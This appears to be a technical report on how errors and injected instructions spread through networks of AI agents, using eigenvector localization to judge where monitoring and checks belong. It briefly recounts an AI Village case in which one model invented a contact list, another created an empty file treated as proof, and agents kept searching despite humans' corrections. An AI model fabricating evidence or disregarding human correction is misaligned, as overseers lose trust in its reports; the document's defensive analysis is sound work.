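# Eigenvector localization and the spread of failures in networks of AI agents

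## Networks of AI agents, their leading eigenvector, and the claim to be tested

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that can affect what the others do or know. Each agent is usually a large language model running in a loop in which it plans a step, acts through a tool, observes the result and repeats. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) define the terms roughly this way in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework they wrote for the Australian government. Mistakes can spread between agents because one agent's output is another's input.

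A matrix, or table of numbers, can describe which agents in a network read which others. Under conditions given below, this matrix has a leading eigenvector, which is the pattern across agents that a small error settles into as it grows. The eigenvector is localized if most of that pattern is concentrated on a handful of agents, and extended if it is not. This report tests whether localization means that the error itself will stay with those agents, so that an operator can limit the damage by watching or isolating them.

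### An orchestrator and its workers

Anthropic's engineering post *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a system in which a lead agent, the orchestrator, receives a user's question, writes a plan and starts several workers in parallel. It typically starts three to five workers, and more than ten for complex research. Each worker searches on its own and reports its findings to the orchestrator, which combines them and may then start more workers. The workers cannot coordinate with each other, so nearly all messages go to or from the orchestrator.

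Such systems have grown to hundreds of agents. One programmer had that many work in parallel to move Bun, a software project, from one programming language to another, with two reviewers on each file, according to Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code*. In the setup described in Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, the workers also share a file system, and the lead agent can check back with them mid-task. Connecting agents is still unusual outside coding tools. The companies that Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026 had many agents but rarely connected them on purpose. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) predicts that interactions between agents will soon increase.

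Suppose something goes wrong at one agent. The agent might state a falsehood, pass on a garbled result from a broken tool, or read a web page where an attacker has planted an instruction and start passing that instruction along. Each of these counts as a perturbation here, and the agent where it first appears is the seed.

An agent may repeat a false claim only to reject it, so repetition alone does not show that the error has spread to that agent. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), whose *From Spark to Fire* supplies much of the model below, say that an agent has adopted a false claim if its output entails the claim or if its conclusion would not hold without it. They count a claim as false if it contradicts the facts of the task or if the agent's own evidence does not support it.

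Reid and colleagues retell a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When o3 told Claude Sonnet to look the list up, Sonnet created an empty file with a fitting name, and every agent that later found it treated it as proof that the list was real. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, while humans kept telling them there was nothing to find.

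### The influence matrix

The influence matrix, A, has one row and one column for each agent. Its entry a_ij, in row i and column j, is the strength with which agent j's output affects agent i. Row i therefore lists what agent i reads, and column j lists who reads agent j. Many texts on networks use the opposite order, which makes a real difference once communication runs mostly one way. For an orchestrator with two workers, with a 1 wherever one agent reads another, the matrix is this:

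| Reader | Orchestrator | Worker 1 | Worker 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Worker 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Worker 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying A by a list of numbers, one per agent, gives a new list in which each agent's number is the sum of the old numbers of the agents it reads, weighted by the entries in its row. An eigenvector is a list v, not all zeros, that this multiplication only rescales, so that Av = λv. The scaling factor λ is its eigenvalue. For the matrix above, (√2, 1, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue √2, about 1.41. The orchestrator's new number is 1 + 1 = 2, which is √2 times √2, and each worker's is √2, which is √2 times 1. The other two eigenvalues are 0 and −√2. The spectral radius, ρ(A), is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues, here √2.

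*Spectral Methods in Microeconomics* (Golub, 2026) sets out the Perron–Frobenius theorem, which applies when no entry of the matrix is negative and every agent can reach every other agent along the links. The theorem guarantees that the spectral radius is then an eigenvalue, and that its eigenvector is unique up to scale and has a positive entry for every agent. This eigenvector is called the leading eigenvector, or leading mode. The orchestrator and its workers can all reach one another because the workers report back, but a pipeline in which work only moves forward doesn't meet this condition.

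If the theorem applies, every agent has a positive entry in the leading eigenvector, so localization is always a matter of degree. The convention is to scale the eigenvector so that the squares of its entries sum to 1, then look at how this squared weight is distributed among the agents. The usual summary is the inverse participation ratio, which is the sum of the fourth powers of the scaled entries. In the three-agent example, the scaled entries are about 0.71, 0.5 and 0.5, so the orchestrator has half of the squared weight and each worker has a quarter.

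### From one round to the next

Let s_i(t) be the probability that agent i has adopted the error at round t. Two more numbers drive the model. The transmission probability β is the chance that one affected agent passes the error to one agent that reads it, per round. The recovery probability δ is the chance that an affected agent drops the error, per round. Xie and colleagues combine them like this:

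s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) × [1 − ∏_j (1 − β a_ij s_j(t))]

The first term is the chance that agent i had the error in the last round and keeps it. The second is the chance that agent i newly adopts the error, which is the chance that it was still unaffected times the chance that at least one of the agents it reads passes the error on. The product over all agents j is the chance that none of them does. The formula treats the agents' states as independent. This assumption is not quite true, but it makes the calculation possible.

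While all the probabilities are small, the bracket is very nearly β times the sum of a_ij s_j(t), and the factor 1 − s_i(t) is nearly 1. What remains is the linear update:

s(t+1) = ((1 − δ)I + βA) s(t)

Here s(t) is the list of probabilities and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a list unchanged. The approximation is good early on, when the probabilities are small, but later it can give values above 100%. When β = 0.5 and an agent reads two others that each have a 1% chance of carrying the error, the exact bracket is 0.9975% and the linear version is 1%. If it reads three others that certainly carry the error, the exact bracket is 87.5% and the linear version is 150%.

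The update is easy to run by hand. Set β = δ = 0.5, values that keep the arithmetic simple and come from no experiment, and give worker 1 a 1% chance of carrying an error. In the first round worker 1 keeps half of that, and the orchestrator, which reads worker 1, picks up the other half. Continuing in the same way gives these percentages:

| Round | Orchestrator | Worker 1 | Worker 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
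| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.563 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.906 | 0.656 | 0.625 |
| 6 | 1.094 | 0.781 | 0.766 |

By round 6 the orchestrator's figure is 1.40 times worker 1's and 1.43 times worker 2's. In the leading eigenvector, both ratios are 1.41. The error started at worker 1, but by this round that has little effect on the pattern.

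This happens because any starting list is a mixture of eigenvectors, and the update multiplies each one by its own factor. If Av = λv, then ((1 − δ)I + βA)v = (1 − δ + βλ)v. In the example, the factors for the three eigenvalues are 1.207, 0.5 and −0.207. After six rounds, the leading part of the mixture has tripled, and each of the other two has shrunk to less than 2% of its original size.

The starting point still affects the size of the cascade. With the seed at the orchestrator instead, the sixth-round values are 1.547, 1.094 and 1.094, in the same proportions as before but 1.41 times as large. Xie and colleagues state as a general rule that a seed excites the leading mode in proportion to the seed's entry in the eigenvector. The rule holds in this example because every link runs both ways with equal strength.

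Golub notes that for repeated multiplication by a matrix to converge, the lengths of the network's loops must also have no common divisor above 1. In the example, every loop has even length, so under A alone an error at the orchestrator would move to the workers, back to the orchestrator, and so on forever. The (1 − δ)I term prevents this for any δ below 1 because it gives each agent a link to itself.

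### The threshold

The largest of the growth factors is 1 − δ + βρ(A). It exceeds 1 exactly when βρ(A) > δ, or in other words when

β/δ > 1/ρ(A)

The right-hand side is the threshold. A small error grows at first if β/δ is above it and fades if β/δ is below it. For the orchestrator and two workers the threshold is 1/√2, about 0.71, so the example, with β/δ = 1, was above it. If β drops to 0.3, the ratio is 0.6 and the growth factor is 0.92, so the error shrinks by about 8% a round. Epidemiologists use the same formula for diseases that people can catch again after recovering, as Pastor-Satorras and Castellano (2018) explain in *Eigenvector localization in real networks and its implications for epidemic spreading*.

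In a network of modest size, the change at the threshold is much less abrupt than one would expect from the algebra. In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) derived a version of the threshold with separate rates for hearing, adopting, rejecting and correcting a claim. In this version, growth begins when a combined factor passes 1. They then simulated errors among 32 agents and counted a run as an outbreak when at least seven agents spread the claim. Outbreaks occurred in 4.6% of runs at a factor of 0.64 and in 19.6% at 1.20, so most errors died out or stayed small even above the threshold.

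The same paper shows that the spectral radius depends heavily on how link strengths are assigned. If every link has a fixed strength, adding links to an agent network tends to raise the spectral radius and with it the risk. If instead each agent has the same fixed amount of influence to divide among its readers, the spectral radius is the same for every network in which each agent has at least one reader. In the example, halving the orchestrator's influence on each of its two workers lowers the spectral radius from 1.41 to 1. It would still be 1 if the orchestrator divided the same total influence among a hundred workers. Which assumption is more realistic for language models is an empirical question that can't be answered just by knowing which agents talk to each other.

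Another difficulty is that agents seem to recover very little. When Xie and colleagues fitted their model to recorded runs on four network layouts, β came out between 0.37 and 0.92 and δ between 0 and 0.025. Any unweighted network in which messages can return to their sender has a spectral radius of at least 1, so its threshold is at most 1. The fitted ratios β/δ are many times higher. At such ratios, the threshold hardly distinguishes one network from another, and the early stage in which the linear update is valid ends quickly. Xie and colleagues call their spectral indicator a heuristic, not a guarantee.

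### Why an operator would want a shortcut

Checking agents takes time and money. Anthropic says multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models process) as an ordinary chat, before any checks are added. Li, Domico and colleagues (2026) point out in *MESA* that checking every message requires more model calls, slows the work and blocks some good messages through false alarms. They also found that, on average, the top 20% of communication channels accounted for more than half of the successful attacks.

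Xie and colleagues measured how many tokens selective checking can save. Their safeguard screens every message against claims it has already confirmed, and the operator then chooses how many of the remaining uncertain claims to verify in full. Verifying all of them used 57,610 tokens per safely completed run and kept the error out of the final output in 94% of runs. Verifying only those that came from hubs, meaning agents that aggregate, summarize or decide, used 30,844 tokens, 46% fewer, and kept the error out in 93% of runs. On LangGraph, the framework in this comparison with a central orchestrator, the two settings used about the same number of tokens, presumably because so many of the claims pass through the hub anyway.

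Neither result is evidence for eigenvectors in particular. Xie and colleagues chose their hubs by role. Li and colleagues rank channels instead of agents, and they even lower the risk score of a channel between well-connected agents, reasoning that such agents can compare what they receive with other sources.

The case for using the leading eigenvector rather than a simple count of links comes from work on epidemics. Pastor-Satorras and Castellano removed the best-connected node from each of two real networks. In one, the eigenvector was concentrated on that node and its neighbours, and the largest eigenvalue fell by 21%. In the other, the eigenvector was concentrated on a densely interlinked core elsewhere, and the eigenvalue did not change. An operator who can protect only a few agents would want to know which kind of network they have.

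### The five premises

Spelled out, the inference from a localized eigenvector to a contained failure needs five premises.

1. **The leading eigenvector is concentrated on few agents.** This is a property of the matrix, and anyone with the matrix can compute it. But the answer depends on the layout of the network and on what counts as few. An orchestrator with half of the squared weight leaves another half on its workers.

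2. **A concentrated eigenvector means few affected agents.** The eigenvector gives the relative sizes of the probabilities while all of them are small. The premise turns this into a headcount at the end. In the example, once the leading pattern has formed, the workers' probabilities grow by the same 21% a round as the orchestrator's, from a lower level.

3. **One eigenvector describes both where a failure starts and where it goes.** A matrix has a right leading eigenvector, which shows where a long-running cascade ends up (the spread eigenvector), and a left one, which shows how strongly a seed at each agent excites the leading mode (the source eigenvector). They coincide when influence is equal in both directions. An orchestrator that gives orders and half-ignores the replies is a different case.

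4. **The communication graph captures how failures travel.** In the AI Village an empty file carried the false belief from agent to agent without any message. New errors can also arise along the way. Parks and Alharthi (2026) report in *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* that, of three layouts, the one with the smallest spectral radius piled up the most error, which they put down to small fresh mistakes at every step.

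5. **Acting on the few agents bounds what happens to the rest.** Isolating an agent that has a large entry can slow the growth of an error. A bound is a stronger thing, since it has to cover errors that start elsewhere, take another route, or slip past the check.

If all five premises hold, an operator can compute one eigenvector, guard the agents it picks out, and rely on the failure staying small. No published experiment seems to have tested this whole claim on AI agents by measuring how localized the eigenvector is and then tracking how far a seeded error spreads. Each premise therefore has to be assessed separately, some from proofs and others from measurements made for different purposes.

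## How to measure whether an eigenvector is concentrated on few agents

To check the first premise, that the leading eigenvector is concentrated on few agents, an operator has to convert its entries into a count of agents. The inverse participation ratio (IPR) is simple to compute but easy to misread. For an orchestrator with a hundred workers, it gives about four agents, while an equally reasonable measure gives about sixty.

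### The inverse participation ratio

For an eigenvector v whose squared entries sum to 1, the formula in *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026) is

IPR = Σ v_i⁴

An agent's squared entry is its share of the total squared weight, so the IPR is the sum of the squared shares. Economists apply the same formula to firms' market shares to measure how concentrated an industry is.

Suppose that m agents share the weight equally and the others have none. Each of the m agents has a squared entry of 1/m and a fourth power of 1/m², so the IPR is m × 1/m² = 1/m, and its reciprocal, 1/IPR, is m. When the weight is uneven, 1/IPR is usually not a whole number, but we can still treat it as an effective number of agents. *Localization Without Disorder* (2026) does the same for the sites that a quantum particle occupies. The orchestrator with two workers had shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so the IPR is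 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/16 = 0.375 and the effective number of agents is 1/0.375 ≈ 2.67.

With N agents, the lowest possible IPR is 1/N, which occurs when all entries are equal. *Principal eigenvector localization and centrality in networks* (Pradhan, C. U. and Jalan, 2019) notes that every connected network in which all nodes have the same number of links has this value. A hundred agents in a ring and a hundred agents all linked to each other both have an IPR of 0.01, although the second group has far more links.

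An IPR of 1 would require all the weight to sit on one agent. This can't happen if every agent can reach every other, because then every entry is positive. If links are also equally strong in both directions and no agent links to itself, no agent can have more than half of the squared weight. This is because the eigenvalue λ equals the sum of v_i a_ij v_j over all pairs of agents. The terms involving agent k add up to 2λv_k², and the remaining terms cannot be negative, so 2λv_k² is at most λ and v_k² is at most 1/2. According to *A lower bound on the entries of the principal eigenvector* (Goldberg, 2014), Papendieck and Recht proved this limit for unweighted networks in 2000, and also proved that only the hub of a star reaches it. A star is a network in which one node links to all the others and there are no other links.

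If no share exceeds a half, the squared shares sum to at most a half, so the effective number of agents is at least two. Goltsev, Dorogovtsev and colleagues (2012), in *Localization and spreading of diseases in complex networks*, showed that two equal hubs joined by a very strong link come close to this minimum. These limits no longer apply when influence is unequal in the two directions. If workers respond to their orchestrator only a tenth as strongly as it responds to them, the orchestrator's share of the squared weight in the spread eigenvector is 91%.

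Papers define "IPR" differently, so comparing published values requires checking the formula. *On the extremal spectral properties of random graphs* (2025) uses the name for the reciprocal, so a large value there means that the eigenvector is extended. Müller and Metz (2025), in *Epidemic threshold and localization of the SIS model on directed complex networks*, multiply the IPR by the number of nodes. Qian, Casiday and colleagues (2026), in *Complexity Reveals the Microscopic Origins of Macroscopic Dynamics*, rescale it to run from 0 for equal entries to 1 for a single node, and use the reciprocal of the rescaled value as their effective number. This effective number can exceed the actual number of agents; for a star of six agents, it is 6.25.

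### The eigenvector of a star

An orchestrator whose workers talk only to it forms a star, so this case is worth deriving in full. Let the hub have entry h and let there be q workers, or leaves, with every link equal to 1 in both directions. Each leaf reads only the hub, so the eigenvector equation for a leaf is λℓ = h. All leaves therefore have the same entry, ℓ = h/λ. The hub reads all q leaves, so its equation is

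λh = qℓ = qh/λ

This gives λ² = q, so the largest eigenvalue is √q and each leaf's entry is h/√q. The squares have to sum to 1:

h² + q(h²/q) = 2h² = 1

The hub's entry is therefore 1/√2 and each leaf's is 1/√(2q). Half of the squared weight is on the hub, however many workers there are, and the workers divide the other half equally. For the IPR, the hub contributes 1/4 and the leaves contribute q × 1/(4q²), so

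IPR = (1 + 1/q)/4

Pastor-Satorras and Castellano print this formula with a minus sign in one passage. This must be a misprint, because with two workers the formula would then give 0.125, and the minimum for three agents is 1/3. The same paper later uses the correct plus sign, which Goltsev and colleagues also find independently.

As q grows, the IPR approaches 1/4 and the effective number approaches four, but the weight is not concentrated on four particular agents. With a hundred workers, the hub has 50% of the squared weight and each worker has 0.5%, so the hub and any three workers together have 51.5%.

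### Squared weight and the plain sum

The squares come from quantum mechanics, where the squared entry at a site is the probability of finding the particle there. A count based on squares therefore counts the places where the particle might be. But in the model of spreading errors, once the leading mode dominates, an agent's probability of carrying the error is proportional to the unsquared entry.

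The expected number of affected agents is the sum of their probabilities, so it depends on the plain sum of the entries. In the star with a hundred workers, when the hub has a 1% chance of carrying the error, each worker has a 0.1% chance. Together the workers account for 0.1 expected affected agents, compared with 0.01 for the hub. The hub therefore has only one eleventh of the plain sum, even though it has half of the squared weight.

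The effective number can also be calculated from these plain shares in the same way as from the squared ones. This gives (Σv_i)²/Σv_i², which also equals m when m agents have equal entries and the rest have entries of zero. For a star, it is (1 + √q)²/2. The table compares the two effective numbers.

| Workers | 1/IPR | Effective number from plain shares | Hub's share of the plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|
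| 2 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 41% |
| 5 | 3.3 | 5.2 | 31% |
| 20 | 3.8 | 15 | 18% |
| 100 | 4.0 | 60.5 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 532 | 3% |

The first count levels off at four, and the second tends towards half of all the agents. Both describe how evenly the expected cases are distributed early on, which is why they should use the plain shares, but neither predicts how many agents will end up with the error. Goltsev and colleagues' formula for the number of infected nodes just above the threshold also uses the plain sum, divided by the sum of the cubes, rather than the IPR.

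An agent's squared weight measures how much the growth of an error depends on that agent. If every link is equally strong in both directions, weakening all of agent k's links by a small fraction lowers the largest eigenvalue by a fraction 2v_k² times as large. In the star with a hundred workers, weakening the hub's links by 10% lowers the eigenvalue by 10%, while doing the same to one worker lowers it by about 0.1%. The error's growth therefore depends far more on the hub than on any one worker, even though most of the expected cases are among the workers. Squared weight can help an operator choose where to intervene, but it is a poor guide to how many agents an error will reach.

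Shares of squared weight and shares of the plain sum can rank two networks differently by concentration. Ruhnau (2000), in *Eigenvector-centrality*, compares a star of eleven nodes with a version in which one leaf hangs from another leaf instead of from the hub. The star's hub has the larger share of squared weight, 50% against 49.3%, but the smaller share of the plain sum, 24.0% against 24.1%. These differences are tiny, but Müller and Metz found a much larger discrepancy in a model of epidemics on very large random networks with one-way links. They set the mean infection rate of the links to half the recovery rate and varied the standard deviation. Near the threshold, for standard deviations between about 0.36 and 0.5, the effective number from the IPR shrinks to a vanishing share of the network, while the one from plain shares remains a fixed share. Their formula for the eigenvector gives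 a fixed share of about 24% at 0.36. They left the reason for the discrepancy to future work.

### The scaling test

What value of the IPR makes an eigenvector localized? Physicists avoid choosing a cutoff by asking how the IPR changes as the network grows. Pastor-Satorras and Castellano (2015), in *Distinct types of eigenvector localization in networks*, generate networks of many sizes by the same rule, average the IPR over at least a hundred networks of each kind, and fit the results to

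IPR ∝ N^(−α)

If α is 1, the effective number of nodes grows in proportion to the network, and the eigenvector is extended. If α is 0, the effective number stays the same as the network grows, as it does for the star. If α is between 0 and 1, the weight sits on a group that grows more slowly than the network, so its share of the nodes shrinks. For example, if α is 1/2 and a network of 100 nodes has 10 effective nodes, a network of 10,000 nodes would have 100, and the share would fall from 10% to 1%.

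The intermediate case is easy to miss. Goltsev and colleagues classed the leading eigenvector of one family of random networks as extended because no fixed number of nodes held the weight. Pastor-Satorras and Castellano later fitted the exponent for that family and found that it was always below 1/2. The weight was on a dense core that grew more slowly than the network.

In large networks, a localized eigenvector has a much higher IPR than an extended one. Martin, Zhang and Newman (2014), in *Localization and centrality in networks*, placed one hub in a random network of a million nodes with an average of ten links each. When the hub had 70 links, the eigenvector was extended, with an IPR on the order of one in a million. When it had 120 links, the eigenvector was localized, and their formulas give an IPR of about 0.2.

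A company running agents has one network of one size, so it can't fit a curve of IPR against size. It could compute the IPR for hypothetical larger versions, but α would then depend on how it assumed the network would grow. Suppose the company has an orchestrator with five workers. If it keeps adding workers under the same orchestrator, the IPR levels off at 1/4, and α is 0. If it instead copies the whole team many times and links the orchestrators in a ring, every copy has an equal share of the weight, so the IPR falls in inverse proportion to the number of copies, and α is 1.

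The growth rule also matters in less contrived cases. *Relating Topological Determinants of Complex Networks to Their Spectral Properties* (Castellano and Pastor-Satorras, 2017) compares two ways of building networks in which a few nodes have very many links. For some distributions of links, the IPR kept falling as network size increased when the links were otherwise random, but levelled off when new nodes were more likely to attach to nodes that already had many links, even though the distribution of links followed the same power law.

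Even when the rule is known, the trend may appear only in very large networks. In one family of networks that Pastor-Satorras and Castellano studied in 2015, the hub's weight was still small below a million nodes and became dominant only above ten million. Trends measured on networks of a few hundred agents could easily lead to the wrong conclusion.

### Measures for a single network

Pastor-Satorras and Castellano acknowledge that any definition of localization is somewhat arbitrary for a single network of fixed size. The raw IPR is also a poor way to compare networks of different sizes. Goltsev and colleagues report an IPR of 0.073 for the friendships in a karate club of 34 people and 0.010 for a network of 192,244 internet routers. The karate club has the higher IPR, but its eigenvector is effectively spread over 14 members, or 40% of the club, while the router network's eigenvector is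 effectively spread over 100 routers, or about 0.05% of the network.

An alternative is to choose a group of agents in advance and add up their squared weights. The result is easy to interpret (for example, the orchestrator has 50%), but the method requires guessing where the weight is. Pastor-Satorras and Castellano tried this on 38 real networks in their 2018 paper, using the star around the best-connected node and the densest core as the groups. In a few networks, neither group had much weight. The eigenvectors there were localized somewhere else, but this measure alone might have suggested that they were extended.

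A second method, which requires no guess, found those other places. It ranks the nodes by squared entry and adds the squared entries, largest first, until the sum reaches 75% of the total. The result is a list of specific agents, which is what an operator needs, but its length can depend heavily on the cutoff. In the star with a hundred workers, the hub alone is enough for 50%, while reaching 75% takes the hub and fifty workers.

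Qian and colleagues use two simpler numbers: the peak weight, which is the largest squared entry, and the tail weight, which is the sum of the other squared entries. They apply them to a different matrix, the Laplacian, and average over many eigenvectors, so their values don't directly describe the leading eigenvector of an influence matrix, but the same definitions can be used for it. In a star network of any size, the peak and tail weights are both 50%, and reporting the tail at least shows how much weight lies outside the hub.

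A small change in the network can move the eigenvector's weight elsewhere, which is a weakness of all these measures. Pradhan and colleagues built a network of 2,408 nodes and 14,806 links from two loosely joined parts, one with a large hub and one in which all nodes had about the same number of links. The IPR was 0.239, with the weight around the hub. When they removed one of the hub's links and added a link in the other part, the eigenvector became extended. They had tuned the two parts to have almost identical largest eigenvalues, so most networks will be less sensitive. But a system that starts new workers mid-task changes its matrix as it runs, so a measurement made at the start may no longer apply by the end.

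### Small teams

Most of this theory concerns networks with thousands or millions of nodes, but the typical research team in Anthropic's system has an orchestrator and three to five workers. The IPR can't vary much at that size. With six agents, it must lie between 0.17 and 0.5 if each link is equally strong in both directions. The next table gives the calculated IPR for three possible teams of six, with all links equal to 1. In the chain, each agent exchanges messages only with its neighbours.

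| Measure | Star | Two-way chain | All linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPR | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Effective number, 1/IPR | 3.3 | 4.7 | 6 |
| Peak weight | 50% | 27% | 17% |
| Agents needed for 75% of squared weight | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Effective number from plain shares | 5.2 | 5.5 | 6 |

The star and the fully linked team are about as different as two teams of six can be, yet their IPRs differ by a factor of only 1.8. Their peak weights differ more, by a factor of three. By plain shares they are almost the same, with 5.2 effective agents in the star and 6 in the fully linked team, so the plain shares give little support to the expectation that a star keeps an error among a few agents.

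The IPR can also be the same for teams that an operator would want to treat differently. Suppose that all six agents are linked but one agent's links are three times as strong as the rest. The IPR is then 0.21, the same as for the chain, although that one agent has 36% of the squared weight, while the two middle agents in the chain have 27% each. Link strengths between language models have to be estimated from a limited number of runs, so differences of a few hundredths in the IPR of a small team may be due only to estimation error.

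Larger deployments are easier to classify. With an orchestrator and a hundred workers, the IPR is 0.25 for the star and 0.01 if everyone is linked to everyone, a gap that no plausible measurement error would hide. But reading 1/IPR as a number of agents is badly misleading for a star of that size, since it gives four agents and the plain shares give sixty.

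## Which network structures concentrate the leading eigenvector

The leading eigenvector of a large network usually concentrates on either a hub and its neighbours or a densely linked group of agents. It tends to concentrate on whichever structure has the larger leading eigenvalue when considered as a separate network. When the two eigenvalues are close, adding one or two agents can shift the eigenvector from one structure to the other.

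### The star and the core

A network's largest eigenvalue is at least as large as that of any part of it, because extra links can only add to what each agent receives. It is therefore at least √q if the network contains a hub with q neighbours, and at least k if it contains a group in which each member has k links to other members.

To find the densest core, remove every agent with only one link, and repeat until no such agents remain. Then do the same for agents with two links, then three, and so on. The densest core is the last group left before a further step would empty the network. Its members usually have similar numbers of links to each other, so its eigenvalue is close to the mean of those numbers. This gives a simple rule for the whole network:

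largest eigenvalue ≈ the larger of √q_max and the mean number of links inside the densest core

Here q_max is the number of links of the best-connected agent.

Chung, Lu and Vu (2003), in *Spectra of random graphs with given expected degrees*, proved an earlier version for random networks in which the chance of a link between two nodes is proportional to the product of their expected numbers of links. Their formula uses ⟨q²⟩/⟨q⟩, the mean squared number of links divided by the mean number, in place of the core. The proof requires one of the two quantities to exceed the other by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the network's size. They warn that taking the larger of the two can give the wrong result when they are closer.

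In power-law networks, the number of nodes with k links falls off as k^(−γ). Their result implies that, if the largest hub in such a network is big enough, √q_max is larger than ⟨q²⟩/⟨q⟩ for γ above 2.5 and smaller for γ between 2 and 2.5.

Castellano and Pastor-Satorras found that 102 of 109 real networks fall in the gap that the proof leaves open. The plain maximum still worked well for simulated random networks, but for one real network it was more than 27 times too high. Replacing ⟨q²⟩/⟨q⟩ with the mean number of links inside the core cut the average relative error from 121% to 28%, and the largest to 72%. The new rule can only underestimate the true value, since the star and the core are both parts of the network. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras acknowledge that its closeness to the true value is a conjecture.

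### An orchestrator and a group of reviewers

Suppose that an orchestrator has 100 workers, and that ten reviewers all read each other. One two-way link joins the orchestrator to one of the reviewers, and every link has strength 1. Without that link, the orchestrator and its workers have a leading eigenvalue of √100 = 10, and the reviewers have a leading eigenvalue of 9. The table shows the calculated leading eigenvector of the joined network as the operator adds reviewers.

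| Reviewers | Eigenvalue of reviewers alone | Largest eigenvalue of whole | Squared weight on orchestrator and workers | Squared weight on reviewers | Effective number, 1/IPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 10.09 | 96% | 4% | 4.3 |
| 11 | 10 | 10.24 | 54% | 46% | 10.3 |
| 12 | 11 | 11.04 | 4% | 96% | 12.9 |

With eleven reviewers, the two parts have the same eigenvalue, and the eigenvector splits almost evenly between them. Adding a twelfth reviewer moves nearly all of the squared weight to the review group, although the orchestrator still has more than eight times as many links as any reviewer. An operator who chose to guard the orchestrator based on the eigenvector for ten reviewers would now be guarding an agent with 2% of the squared weight.

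Each extra member raises the leading eigenvalue much more in a group whose members all read each other than in a star. Twelve reviewers who all read each other have the same leading eigenvalue as an orchestrator with 121 workers, and fifty reviewers match an orchestrator with 2,401. The eigenvalue also depends on the strength of the links. If reviewers influenced each other only half as strongly as the orchestrator and its workers do, 21 reviewers would be needed to match an orchestrator with 100 workers.

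Pradhan and Jalan (2018), in *From Spectra to Localized Networks*, give a similar example with a large competing group. They joined a wheel, which is a star whose outer nodes also form a ring, to a network of 500 nodes with six links each. With 24 nodes, the wheel had an eigenvalue of 5.89, just below the larger network's 6, and the IPR was 0.002, which corresponds to about 500 nodes. With 26 nodes, the wheel's eigenvalue was 6.09 and the IPR was 0.17, which corresponds to about six nodes.

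Errors can still spread in the part with the smaller eigenvalue. With twelve reviewers, the second-largest eigenvalue of the joined network is exactly 10, and 96% of the squared weight of its eigenvector is on the orchestrator and workers. If β = 0.05 and δ = 0.2, the leading pattern grows by 35% a round and the second by 30%. An error that starts at the orchestrator could therefore spread widely among the workers before the leading pattern dominates.

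The competition also depends on the assumption that an agent can influence any number of readers at full strength. If every agent instead has the same total influence and divides it equally among its readers, as in one case that Niu and colleagues considered, each agent's entry in the spread eigenvector is proportional to its number of links. The orchestrator then has 92% of the squared weight with ten reviewers and still has 87% with twelve.

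### How many links a hub needs

In the example, most agents outside the review group have only one link. In a network where ordinary agents also talk to each other, a hub can concentrate the leading eigenvector only if it has far more links than they do. Goltsev and colleagues worked out how many by studying a tree in which the hub has q links and every other node has B + 1, with one leading back towards the hub and B leading further out.

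By symmetry, all nodes at the same distance n from the hub have the same entry, f_n. Each reads one node closer to the hub and B nodes further away, so

λf_n = f_(n−1) + Bf_(n+1)

Now try a solution in which the entry shrinks by a constant factor a with each step, f_n = f_0/aⁿ. Substituting it gives λ = a + B/a. The hub reads q nodes at distance 1, so its own equation is λf_0 = qf_0/a, or λ = q/a. The two expressions for λ agree if a² = q − B, and therefore

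λ = q/√(q − B)

The eigenvector's entries shrink by a factor of a with each step away from the hub, while the number of nodes grows by a factor of B. The total squared weight is finite only if a² is greater than B, so the eigenvector can be localized around the hub only if the hub has more than 2B links.

For this pattern to be the leading one, its eigenvalue must also exceed that of the surrounding network. Far from the hub every node has B + 1 links, and a network in which all nodes have B + 1 links has an extended eigenvector with eigenvalue B + 1. Setting q/√(q − B) > B + 1, squaring and rearranging gives

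(q − (B + 1))(q − (B² + B)) > 0

A hub has more than B + 1 links by definition, so the condition is **q > B² + B**. If ordinary agents have five links each, B is 4 and a hub needs more than 20 links. If the hub's links are w times as strong as the others, it needs more than (B² + B)/w² links. In the same example, six links would be enough if they were twice as strong as the others.

Martin and colleagues reached the same condition by applying random matrix theory to their random network with one added hub, assuming that the mean number of links per node, c, is large. The hub's pattern becomes the leading one when the hub has more than c(c + 1) links. Following a link in such a network leads to a node with c further links on average, so c corresponds to B and the formulas match.

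The change is abrupt. A hub with q links has a share (q − 2B)/(2q − 2B) of the squared weight, which is already 45% at the threshold of 110 links when B = 10. With 120 links, the hub has 45%, its neighbours together have 50%, and the rest of the network has 5%, however large it is.

A hub with between 2B and B² + B links has its own localized pattern, but it isn't the leading one. Similarly, *Delocalization Transition for Critical Erdős–Rényi Graphs* proves that in sparse random networks, each node with more than twice the average number of links produces two separate eigenvalues, both smaller in size than the leading one.

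Goltsev and colleagues also tested their formulas on a simulated power-law network of 100,000 nodes with a mean of ten links per node. They estimated that a hub needed about 214 links to concentrate the leading eigenvector. For the largest hub, which had 323 links, they predicted an eigenvalue of 18.35 and an IPR of 0.23, and measured 18.47 and 0.21. The second eigenvector was concentrated on the second-largest hub, which had 254 links.

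The derivation uses a tree, but its conclusion applies to networks that look like trees only near the hub and have loops further out. In a finite hierarchy of agents with no loops, the ordinary nodes can't produce an eigenvalue above 2√B, so a hub deep inside it needs only a little more than 2B links to concentrate the leading eigenvector. With B = 4, that is about eight links instead of 20.

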